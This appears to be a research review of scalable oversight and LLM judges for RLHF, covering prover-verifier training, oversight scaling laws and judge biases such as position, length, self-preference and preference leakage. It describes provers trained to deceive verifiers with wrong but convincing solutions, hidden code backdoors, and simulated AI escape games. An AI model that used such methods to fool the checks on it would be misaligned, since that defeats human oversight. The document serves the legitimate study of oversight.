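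The team first showed why such training might be necessary. When they trained the prover with PPO and rewarded only correct final answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the PPO training continued.

The alternative was a game played over several rounds. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a Bradley–Terry loss. The prover then trained with PPO in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". In both roles it had to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the helpful prover's had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong. The team added these solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round.

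The reward depended on how far a solution scored above the average for its batch. In the helpful role, a correct solution scoring 0.8 above average earned 0.8, and an incorrect one with the same score earned −0.8. The sneaky role reversed the signs. In either role, any solution that scored no higher than average earned −1, correct or not. This reward trained the prover mainly to be convincing, and it worked better than a version that put correctness first.

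Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a legibility tax.

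Training worked with verifiers that had between 0.1% and 1.6% of the prover's compute. At 0.01%, training was unstable and produced a weak prover. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also note that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures.

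In another experiment, closer to ordinary RLHF, the prover was trained only to raise the verifier's score. The verifier still became somewhat more robust over the rounds, but people's accuracy at checking the solutions did not change significantly. This comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weak evidence that the two roles are necessary.

The method requires known answers, since the prover's reward and the verifier's training both depend on whether each solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues tested it on only one set of fairly easy problems. They didn't show that a prover trained this way would also write clearer answers to questions without an answer key, where RLHF is most useful.

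### How success changes with the gap

Each of these experiments covers only a few pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many more, using games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles. Elo is a rating system from chess, and with ratings G for the overseer and H for the opponent, the overseer's chance of success is

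p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

If the ratings are equal, the chance is 50%. If the opponent leads by 400 points, it is about 9%.

The team then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' responses. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line and finally level off. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern.

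They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | find the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | detect a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

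Debate looks much safer than the other games, but its estimate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

Oversight can also proceed in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps between models make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three stages each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 51%. Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the highest overall chance of success.

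In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the programming game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

These estimates are a poor guide to exactly how large a gap an RLHF experiment can tolerate. The games are simple, the opponents misbehaved only because they were instructed to, and Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect people's taste. Engels and colleagues list RLHF among the settings future work should test.

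### Less ability, less information or less time

The experiments weaken the judge in three ways, and each resembles a different problem with human supervision.

| What the judge lacks | Human situation it resembles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | a person grading work in a field they don't understand | the particular mistakes that people make |
| Information | a person judging a summary without the source document | arguments that remain too hard even with the document |
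| Time | a contractor checking many answers quickly | problems that more time wouldn't make easier |

A smaller judge model is best suited to studying policies that outperform their graders. When graders lack documents or time, there are more direct remedies, such as giving them the documents or paying for more of their time. A developer whose contractors rush through long answers may learn more from a timed test with people than from a smaller judge.

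These disadvantages can occur together. Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover against a weaker verifier, then tested its solutions on people who had too little time. They were surprised that training for the small verifier also helped people check the solutions. But the problems were easy enough that the contractors could probably have checked most solutions with more time, so the experiment is weak evidence about work that is beyond people's ability.

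People have sometimes served as the weak supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people work on difficult tasks while chatting with an unreliable assistant. These participants did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it. A small model might not have used the assistant's help as well.

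*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human judges and weaker AI judges. The debater was the same in every condition, and the experiment measured what each judge believed before and after the debate. The gap in ability between debater and judge was largest for people and open-source models, so a smaller gap can't explain people's success. Someone who tested only weak models as judges could have concluded that debate doesn't help people either.

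## How judges favour position, length and their own family

A judge model is a good substitute for people only where its verdicts resemble theirs. In an influential early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people in 80 to 85% of comparisons between pairs of chatbot responses, and people agreed with one another in 81 to 82%.

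People and judge models can have similar agreement rates but make different kinds of error. When people disagree about close cases, their errors go in both directions and largely cancel over hundreds of comparisons. If a judge model's errors are just as frequent but always favour the longer response, it will overrate every policy that writes at length.

Zheng and colleagues tested judges for three such biases. To test for position bias, they showed judges pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude v1 for 24%. To test for length bias, they took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 about 9%.

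They also looked for self-enhancement, now usually called self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to settle whether the bias was real. Those judges are now obsolete, but researchers still test for all three biases.

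### Judging each pair in both orders

Researchers usually test for position bias by showing the judge each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks the same response both times, that response wins. If its choice changes, they commonly record a tie.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran this test on judges from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 (from the Chinese company 01.AI). Swapping the order changed the winner for 55.4% of pairs on average. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

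Random mistakes can't explain the highest of these rates. Suppose a judge has a steady preference for one response and picks it with probability p each time. Its two verdicts differ with probability

2p(1 − p),

which is never more than 50%, the rate for coin flips. Now suppose the judge ignores the content and picks whichever response comes first with probability q. The winner then changes with probability

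q² + (1 − q)².

For q = 0.88 this gives 79%, which is Gemma's rate. The Llama and Qwen rates are below 50%, so they could come from random mistakes, a milder position bias or both.

If a researcher always put the trained policy's response first, a judge like Gemma would give the policy a win rate of nearly 88% whatever the response said. Randomising the order removes this advantage but pushes every win rate towards 50%. Judging both orders also removes it and shows how often the verdict changes with the order, but a pair with contradictory verdicts counts as a tie even when one response is much better. With the Gemma judge, about four fifths of the comparisons didn't show which response was better.

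### Length

Padding isolates length bias because it adds words but no information. But padded responses are artificial, so benchmarks also adjust for length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a model that predicts the judge's choice from the two systems, the instruction and the difference in response length. It then recalculates the win rate as if the lengths were equal. Arena-Hard's style control works similarly.

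Recent judges still rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that practising physicians had submitted to a medical search tool. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote it and its position in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.7 to 3 places.

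These figures don't prove that the judges were wrong, because a longer medical answer may contain details that a physician would want. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which long clinical answers kept their high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions, where extra detail can't justify a high score.

The statistical adjustment has the opposite weakness. If training makes a policy's answers longer because they are more complete, adjusting for length removes part of a real improvement. Reporting the win rate with and without the adjustment shows how much of the gain depends on length, but only a person can judge whether the extra length was useful.

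### Why self-preference is hard to measure

How often a judge picks its own answer is a poor test of bias, since a strong model's answer may simply be better. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. The panel as a whole also placed Opus's answers first by a wide margin, so Opus probably deserved most of its high ranking. The two Qwen judges ranked their own answers above only 30% and 19% of the competing ones, but their answers were the weakest, so even a biased judge might have ranked them low.

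In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, to separate justified from harmful self-preference. Self-preference is justified when a judge prefers its own correct answer to another model's wrong one, and harmful when it prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But when these models got a question wrong, they were more inclined than weaker models to prefer their own wrong answer. Writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference.

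Most requests in RLHF have no answer that a program can check, so researchers need another way to account for quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every response out of 10, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised soaking a dirty showerhead in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

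The measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own response from pairs classed as equal in quality, minus a baseline from pairs that don't include its own. Across 20 models, more capable models did not reliably show less self-preference. The definition of equal quality is the weak point, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same response, more than twice the margin that separates equal pairs from unequal ones. Human experts confirmed the classification for 79.8% of pairs in a sample of difficult cases.

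Researchers can also test for family bias without quality scores. They give the same response to several judges, then compare the verdict of the model that wrote it, or of another model from the same family, with the verdicts of the other judges.

### Judge, candidate and interaction

Awuni and colleagues used this approach to measure family preference. A model from each of their four families answered 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench, a collection of real user requests. Four responses to a prompt form six pairs. Each of the four judges saw each pair in both orders, so the experiment contains

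194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments.

According to the paper, no judge graded its own responses, so any extra support for a relative is family preference and not self-preference.

A response gets 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. P(j, c) is the average that judge family j gives to candidate family c, and the model divides it into four parts:

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + γ(j, c).

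Here μ is the overall average, a(j) is how favourably the judge rates candidates overall, and b(c) is how well the candidate does across all judges. The interaction γ(j, c) is the extra support this judge gives this candidate beyond these three terms. Family preference is the interaction when the judge and candidate come from the same family.

Every comparison shares out exactly one point, so each judge gives an average of 0.5. That makes μ equal to 0.5 and a(j) equal to zero. The candidate effect doesn't disappear so easily. The obvious way to measure a judge's family preference is to subtract its average support for the other three families from its support for its own family, f. Because the judge's four averages add up to 2, the result is

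(4/3) × (P(f, f) − 0.5) = (4/3) × (b(f) + γ(f, f)).

This naive comparison includes b(f), so a judge from a strong family looks biased and a judge from a weak family looks fair. The alternative is to take the support one candidate family gets from its own judge and subtract the average support it gets from the other three judges. The candidate effect is the same in both terms, so it cancels and leaves (4/3) × γ(f, f), labelled "lift" in the table.

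| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift | Naive comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The Llama lift is 0.034 before rounding. The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family 7.6 percentage points more than the other judges did. The naive comparison makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge look neutral because it doesn't separate bias from response strength. Qwen's responses were the strongest of the four, which added 0.084 to its naive figure, and Yi's were the weakest, which subtracted 0.080. Across the families, the naive figure had a correlation of 0.95 with response strength.

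The average lift was 0.067, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.053 to 0.084. Each family's interval was also above zero, though the lower bound for Llama was only just above it (0.007 to 0.060).

### Quality, carelessness and the human check

Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human verdicts. Three researchers in language processing labelled 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the responses. The team discarded one researcher's labels, which hardly agreed with the others', under criteria set in advance. The other two researchers agreed on 266 pairs.

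In a regression on 248 of these pairs, sharing a family with the judge had a coefficient of 0.370 without the human verdict as a control and 0.382 with it. Either figure means the odds of support were about 45% higher when the judge came from the same family. Adding the human verdict could hardly have changed this result, because all four judges graded the same responses, so response quality was already equal across judges.

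Differences in the judges' ability are a more serious alternative explanation. A careless judge pulls every family's support towards 0.5. Since Yi's responses were weak, a careless Yi judge would give them more support than careful judges would, without favouring them. Similarly, a careful Qwen judge would give the strong Qwen responses more support than careless judges would.

Carelessness doesn't easily explain the Gemma figures. The other judges gave Gemma's responses 0.459, and carelessness could have raised the Gemma judge's figure to 0.5 at most, but it was 0.543. Gemma therefore provides the best evidence of family preference, even though its judge was by far the most sensitive to position.

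The judges in this experiment were also not very accurate. They matched the human consensus on 57.1% of pairs, whereas always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%. The 57.1% figure isn't directly comparable with the 2023 agreement rates, because ties counted as a separate verdict, but a researcher choosing a judge today would expect better.

### Quantised models from 2024

All four families date from 2024. The main run used quantised versions, which store each parameter in about four bits to save memory. Quantisation makes a model slightly less accurate and could have affected judges unequally, so Awuni and colleagues repeated the judging at 16-bit precision on 66 of the prompts. They found an average lift of 0.066, almost the same as before.

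That match is partly a coincidence, because the repeat used the smaller model from each family (7 to 9 billion parameters), while the main result came from the larger ones (27 to 72 billion). With the smaller models in quantised form, the average lift was 0.046. The repeat is still good evidence that quantisation didn't create the effect, but it is weaker evidence of the effect's exact size, and the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero.

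The size of the lift also depended on other choices. The average lift was 0.039 on the WildBench prompts and 0.077 on the others. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the overall average to 0.037. Across 72 versions of the analysis, which varied the prompts, the size of the judges and the treatment of ties, the average lift ranged from 0.039 to 0.231.

A lift of 6.7 points would matter on a leaderboard. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a May 2026 copy of the AlpacaEval top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points. This is only a rough comparison, because AlpacaEval uses a different judge and score.

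Awuni and colleagues also measured how often the choice of judges changed the winner of a pair. Panels in which a judge shared a family with one candidate disagreed with a balanced panel of all four judges on 18.5% of pairs. A Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3%, but most of that disagreement comes from position bias, not family preference.

### Recognition or familiarity

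One explanation of self-preference is that a model recognises its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this on news summaries. Models distinguished their own summaries from those of people and other models more often than chance. When the team fine-tuned models to be better or worse at this, their self-preference rose or fell with it. This suggests that recognition contributes to self-preference, but fine-tuning a model to recognise its own style may also change how highly it rates that style.

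Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that familiarity causes self-preference. Their judges rated responses with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can easily predict, more highly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own responses usually have low perplexity for that model because it chose tokens to which it gave high probability. On this account, a judge can favour its own responses without identifying them as its own.

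Familiarity can also explain why a judge would favour its own family, since models with similar pretraining tend to assign high probability to the same text. Awuni and colleagues measured this on the first 400 characters of each response. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when the judge and the response came from the same family and −1.38 when they didn't. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4, so text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable.

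They then added predictability to a regression that already accounted for the strength, style and length of the responses. The coefficient for sharing a family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In terms of odds, the advantage of a model from the judge's own family fell from about 35% to 12%, which was still statistically significant.

Familiarity may not cause 61% of family preference, because coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a variable is added even if that variable isn't part of the cause. Two models from the same family may also favour the same content in an answer, which would make the answer both predictable to the judge and highly rated. A better test would be to make responses more or less predictable to the judge without changing their quality, and check whether its verdicts change.

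### Judges from 2026 on medical questions

The medical study provides evidence about much stronger judges. Ansari and colleagues included two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and hid their names from the judges. Their main measure for an answer is

(average place given by the other seven judges) − (place given by its own model).

A positive number means the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Like the lift, this measure compares judges on the same answer, so the candidate effect cancels. Every judge's places also average 4.5, so a judge's general harshness or generosity can't affect the result.

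Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The average places in the table come from the reported differences and how often each judge ranked its own answer above another.

| Judge | Its answers' average place with other judges | Average place with itself | Difference | Difference in score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
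| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The last column shows why raw scores can mislead about whether a judge favours its own answers. Unlike a ranking, a raw score includes the judge effect a(j). GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them above 94% of the competition, so it must have marked the other models' answers down even more.

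The differences in rank also don't compare the judges' biases fairly. Other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average, so its difference could not have been much larger than 0.97. Careless ranking moves every answer towards the middle of the list, which could explain the small advantage that the Qwen models gave their own weak answers.

Sol, Terra and Opus ranked their own answers 1.4 on average. They can't all be right, because three answers to the same question can't average better than second place. Random errors don't explain the result, since they would have moved the models' own answers down the ranking. Physicians have not yet finished checking the answers, so any one of the models could in principle be right to rank its own answer highly.

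Ansari and colleagues also report that judges placed their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's verdict on itself, so it can't separate family preference from self-preference. The two averages together do allow a rough estimate. Suppose that, compared with judges from other families, a model places its own answer w places higher and its relative places it s places higher. If the family figure gives both judges equal weight, then

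(w + s)/2 = 1.27 and w − s/7 = 1.22.

The second equation follows because the relative is one of the seven other judges. The solution is w ≈ 1.4 and s ≈ 1.2, so relatives would favour the answer almost as strongly as its author does. The estimate is an average over all eight models, so it doesn't show how any one family behaves. It is also based on one answer per model and one ranking per judge for each question.

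In the simulated consultations, self-preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with conversation length. Judges' self-preference can therefore vary between tasks, even with the same competitors.

### Smaller and opposite effects

Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) found a smaller self-preference effect in *CAREBench*, a benchmark of how models respond to risks to children. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, marked responses as acceptable or unacceptable. The failure rates each judge gave each model showed no strong sign of self-preference, so the team fitted a regression with separate effects for the judge, the model that wrote the response and a match between the two.

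When the judge and the model it judged came from the same family, the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower (regression coefficient −0.350, p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). This would reduce a response's chance of failing from 30% to about 23%. The paper describes this as leniency towards the judge's own family, but the regression appears to cover five models, and the only one from each judge's family is the judge itself. The coefficient would then measure self-preference.

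This leniency made little difference to the main comparisons because the gaps between models were much larger. GPT-5.4 failed 58% of prompts and Opus 4.6 failed 7%, and their order did not change when Krishna-Kumar and colleagues removed Opus from the panel. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 all failed between 31.9% and 33.6%, close enough that a bias of this size in a single judge could decide their order.

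In one RLHF experiment, two of the three judges favoured their own family. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models from the same three families then judged the feedback. By the same measure as the lift, the Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and the Llama judge by 2.6. The Qwen judge gave its family 2.8 points less than the other judges did.

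The larger Qwen judge in Awuni and colleagues' experiment was the same size and from the same series, but it favoured its family by 7.6 points. Stahl and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so part of the difference may be chance. The task was also much narrower, and the comparisons included policies trained with reinforcement learning, which may have made their writing less typical of their family. A family preference measured on general chat prompts therefore can't be used reliably to correct the results of another experiment.

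Evidence of bias is more consistent for images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process images and text write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for each judge's generosity and each writer's quality, they found all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models also favoured one another, which the team attributes to shared components and training data. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, by contrast, reports a null result for family bias.

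### Hidden names, rubrics and mixed panels

Hiding the names of the models does little to prevent self-preference. The judges in the medical study saw no names in the main experiment. When Ansari and colleagues showed the names on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. If judges favoured an answer mainly because they recognised it as their own, showing the names should have increased self-preference. The result fits familiarity better but doesn't rule out recognition, because a judge might recognise its own style without a label, or try to appear fair when it sees its own name.

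Rubrics haven't eliminated self-preference either. Judges in the medical study scored each answer for accuracy, clinical usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness before ranking them. When judges ranked answers to a sample of 100 questions without these criteria, self-preference was 1.26 places, almost the same as with them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used lists of yes-or-no criteria and found self-preference even when the criteria were fully objective.

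How a judge applies the criteria may matter. Ansari and colleagues allowed the final ranking to differ from the scores, so a judge could score an answer by the rubric and then rank it by overall impression. Yang and colleagues instead had judges compare responses on one dimension at a time, and report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Most of the bias would remain even if the same reduction held for other judges and tasks.

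Using judges from several families limits the influence of any one of them. In the story experiment, the three judges' majority vote agreed with human ratings better than any single judge did, and Koyama and colleagues reduced bias in caption scores by combining several models. A panel works less well if one family supplies most of its judges or one judge has most of the weight. In CAREBench, the team gave Opus 4.6 70% of the weight because this weighting agreed best with human labels, then checked the ranking with other weights.

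Researchers can also leave the policy's family out of the panel. Liu and colleagues did this when they ruled out Qwen3 as a gold judge for training Qwen3 judges. This removes the most obvious conflict but not preference leakage, which is a judge's bias towards models trained on data that the judge or a related model generated.

A judge's preference for its own family affects some RLHF comparisons more than others. If a Llama judge compares a trained Llama policy with its own starting model, both responses come from the judge's family, so much of the preference should cancel out. It doesn't cancel out when the baseline comes from another family, or when the experiment compares a Llama policy with a Qwen one. Some bias may remain even in the first case, because training may make the policy's responses more or less predictable to the judge. A researcher can check for this by having a judge from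 another family grade the same pairs in both orders. If the two judges' grades show clearly different improvements over the starting model, the result depends on the choice of judge, and human labels on a sample of the pairs can help the researcher decide which judge to trust.

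## Errors that related models share

A judge can overrate a response because it shares an error with the model that wrote it, even if it doesn't favour that model. Suppose a policy dates a treaty to 1714, the correct year is 1713, and the judge would also have answered 1714. The judge marks the answer as correct, and it would do the same for any other model that made the mistake. Removing favouritism therefore wouldn't fix the judge's error.

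The usual tests of family preference can't detect errors that all the judges make, because these tests compare the judges' verdicts on the same response and the shared errors cancel out. Researchers need human ratings or questions with known answers to find these errors.

### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. It uses published answers from two leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

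| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

The last two rows come from a regression that separates the effects. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. On HELM, ability mattered much more than developer, so two strong models from different developers could share more errors than two weak models from the same one.

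Random choice is a weak baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was an attractive one. People might also choose it. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, since two good models that both choose the right answer would be counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong.

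Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each company and marked the other models by its answers. This changes a model's apparent accuracy by

(share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where only the marked model is right).

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 of the judge's 80, so both are wrong on 15 questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weaker model's answers as correct. A stronger model gets 90 right, including 76 of the judge's 80, so it and the judge are both wrong on six questions. At the same rate of agreement, the judge marks about 80 of its answers as correct. The measured gap between the models is about 16 points instead of the true 30, although the judge favours neither model.

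Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones. In RLHF, a judge would therefore lower a policy's score when the policy stopped making a mistake that the judge still makes.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this:

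CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has k options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

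The table compares two invented pairs of models on 100 questions with four options. Each model puts all its probability on one answer.

| | Two models with 80% accuracy | Two models with 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 91 |
| Only one right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 1 |
| Observed agreement | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Expected agreement | 0.65 | 0.90 |
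| CAPA | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The more accurate pair agrees more often but is hardly more alike than two independent models would be. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities, so two models that give an option 51% and 49% count as similar even when their top choices differ. The formula assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so a plausible wrong option raises CAPA as well as Kim and colleagues' figures.

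Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges score similar models higher. Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%.

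Judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between the judge and the model being judged. Much of this reflects accuracy, because weak models are less similar to a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias and compare it to recruiters preferring candidates like themselves. But a judge that accepts the answers it would have given would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that judges favor models because they are similar.

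The same measure helps explain weak-to-strong training, in which a strong student learns from a weak supervisor's labels, as in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the supervisors.

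A dissimilar supervisor may help because it knows things the student doesn't. In one experiment, a student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right and a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Some of that could be ordinary variation between training runs, which would also change which questions a student gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and harder questions explained little of it. Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but both teams used Hugging Face's leaderboard, so the two results are not fully independent. Neither team measured similarity on open-ended requests like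 the ones common in RLHF.

### Preference leakage

A policy can also become related to a judge through its training data, even if the two models have different developers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three relations between the model that writes the training data and the judge. The two can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both can belong to the same family.

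GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used pretrained students because an instruction-tuned one might already have learned from another model's responses. The same three models then compared pairs of students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

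Suppose student A learned from model a and student B from model b. If W(A, a) is student A's win rate with a as the judge, and M(A) is its average win rate with the two judges, then

leakage score = ½ [ (W(A, a) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, b) − M(B)) / M(B) ].

If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 40% when the other student's teacher is, both fractions are (60 − 50)/50, and the score is 20%.

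The score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral and 27.9% with Qwen. For students of Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. The score was almost zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, but those two judges could still have been biased. The score measures only how the judges differ, so it would also be zero if both favoured GPT-4o's student equally.

The team compared the kinds of relation by changing how the judge was related to the data, using the Mistral models trained on outputs from GPT-4o and Gemini.

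| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

Leakage was highest when the judge had written the data. It was almost as high under inheritance, where a model trained on the judge's outputs wrote the data for a new student, so an extra generation of training did little to remove the judge's influence. A shared family name mattered much less, though the judges from a different series were also older and probably weaker. Less consistent verdicts would have lowered the leakage score even if the preference were the same.

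The training method also made a large difference. The score was 23.6% when the student was fine-tuned on responses that GPT-4o and Gemini had written, and 5.2% when they only chose between responses and the student trained on their choices with DPO. In an RLHF experiment, the model that wrote the supervised fine-tuning examples may therefore matter more than the model that labelled the preference pairs. This comparison covers one pair of students, and the team didn't test PPO or GRPO.

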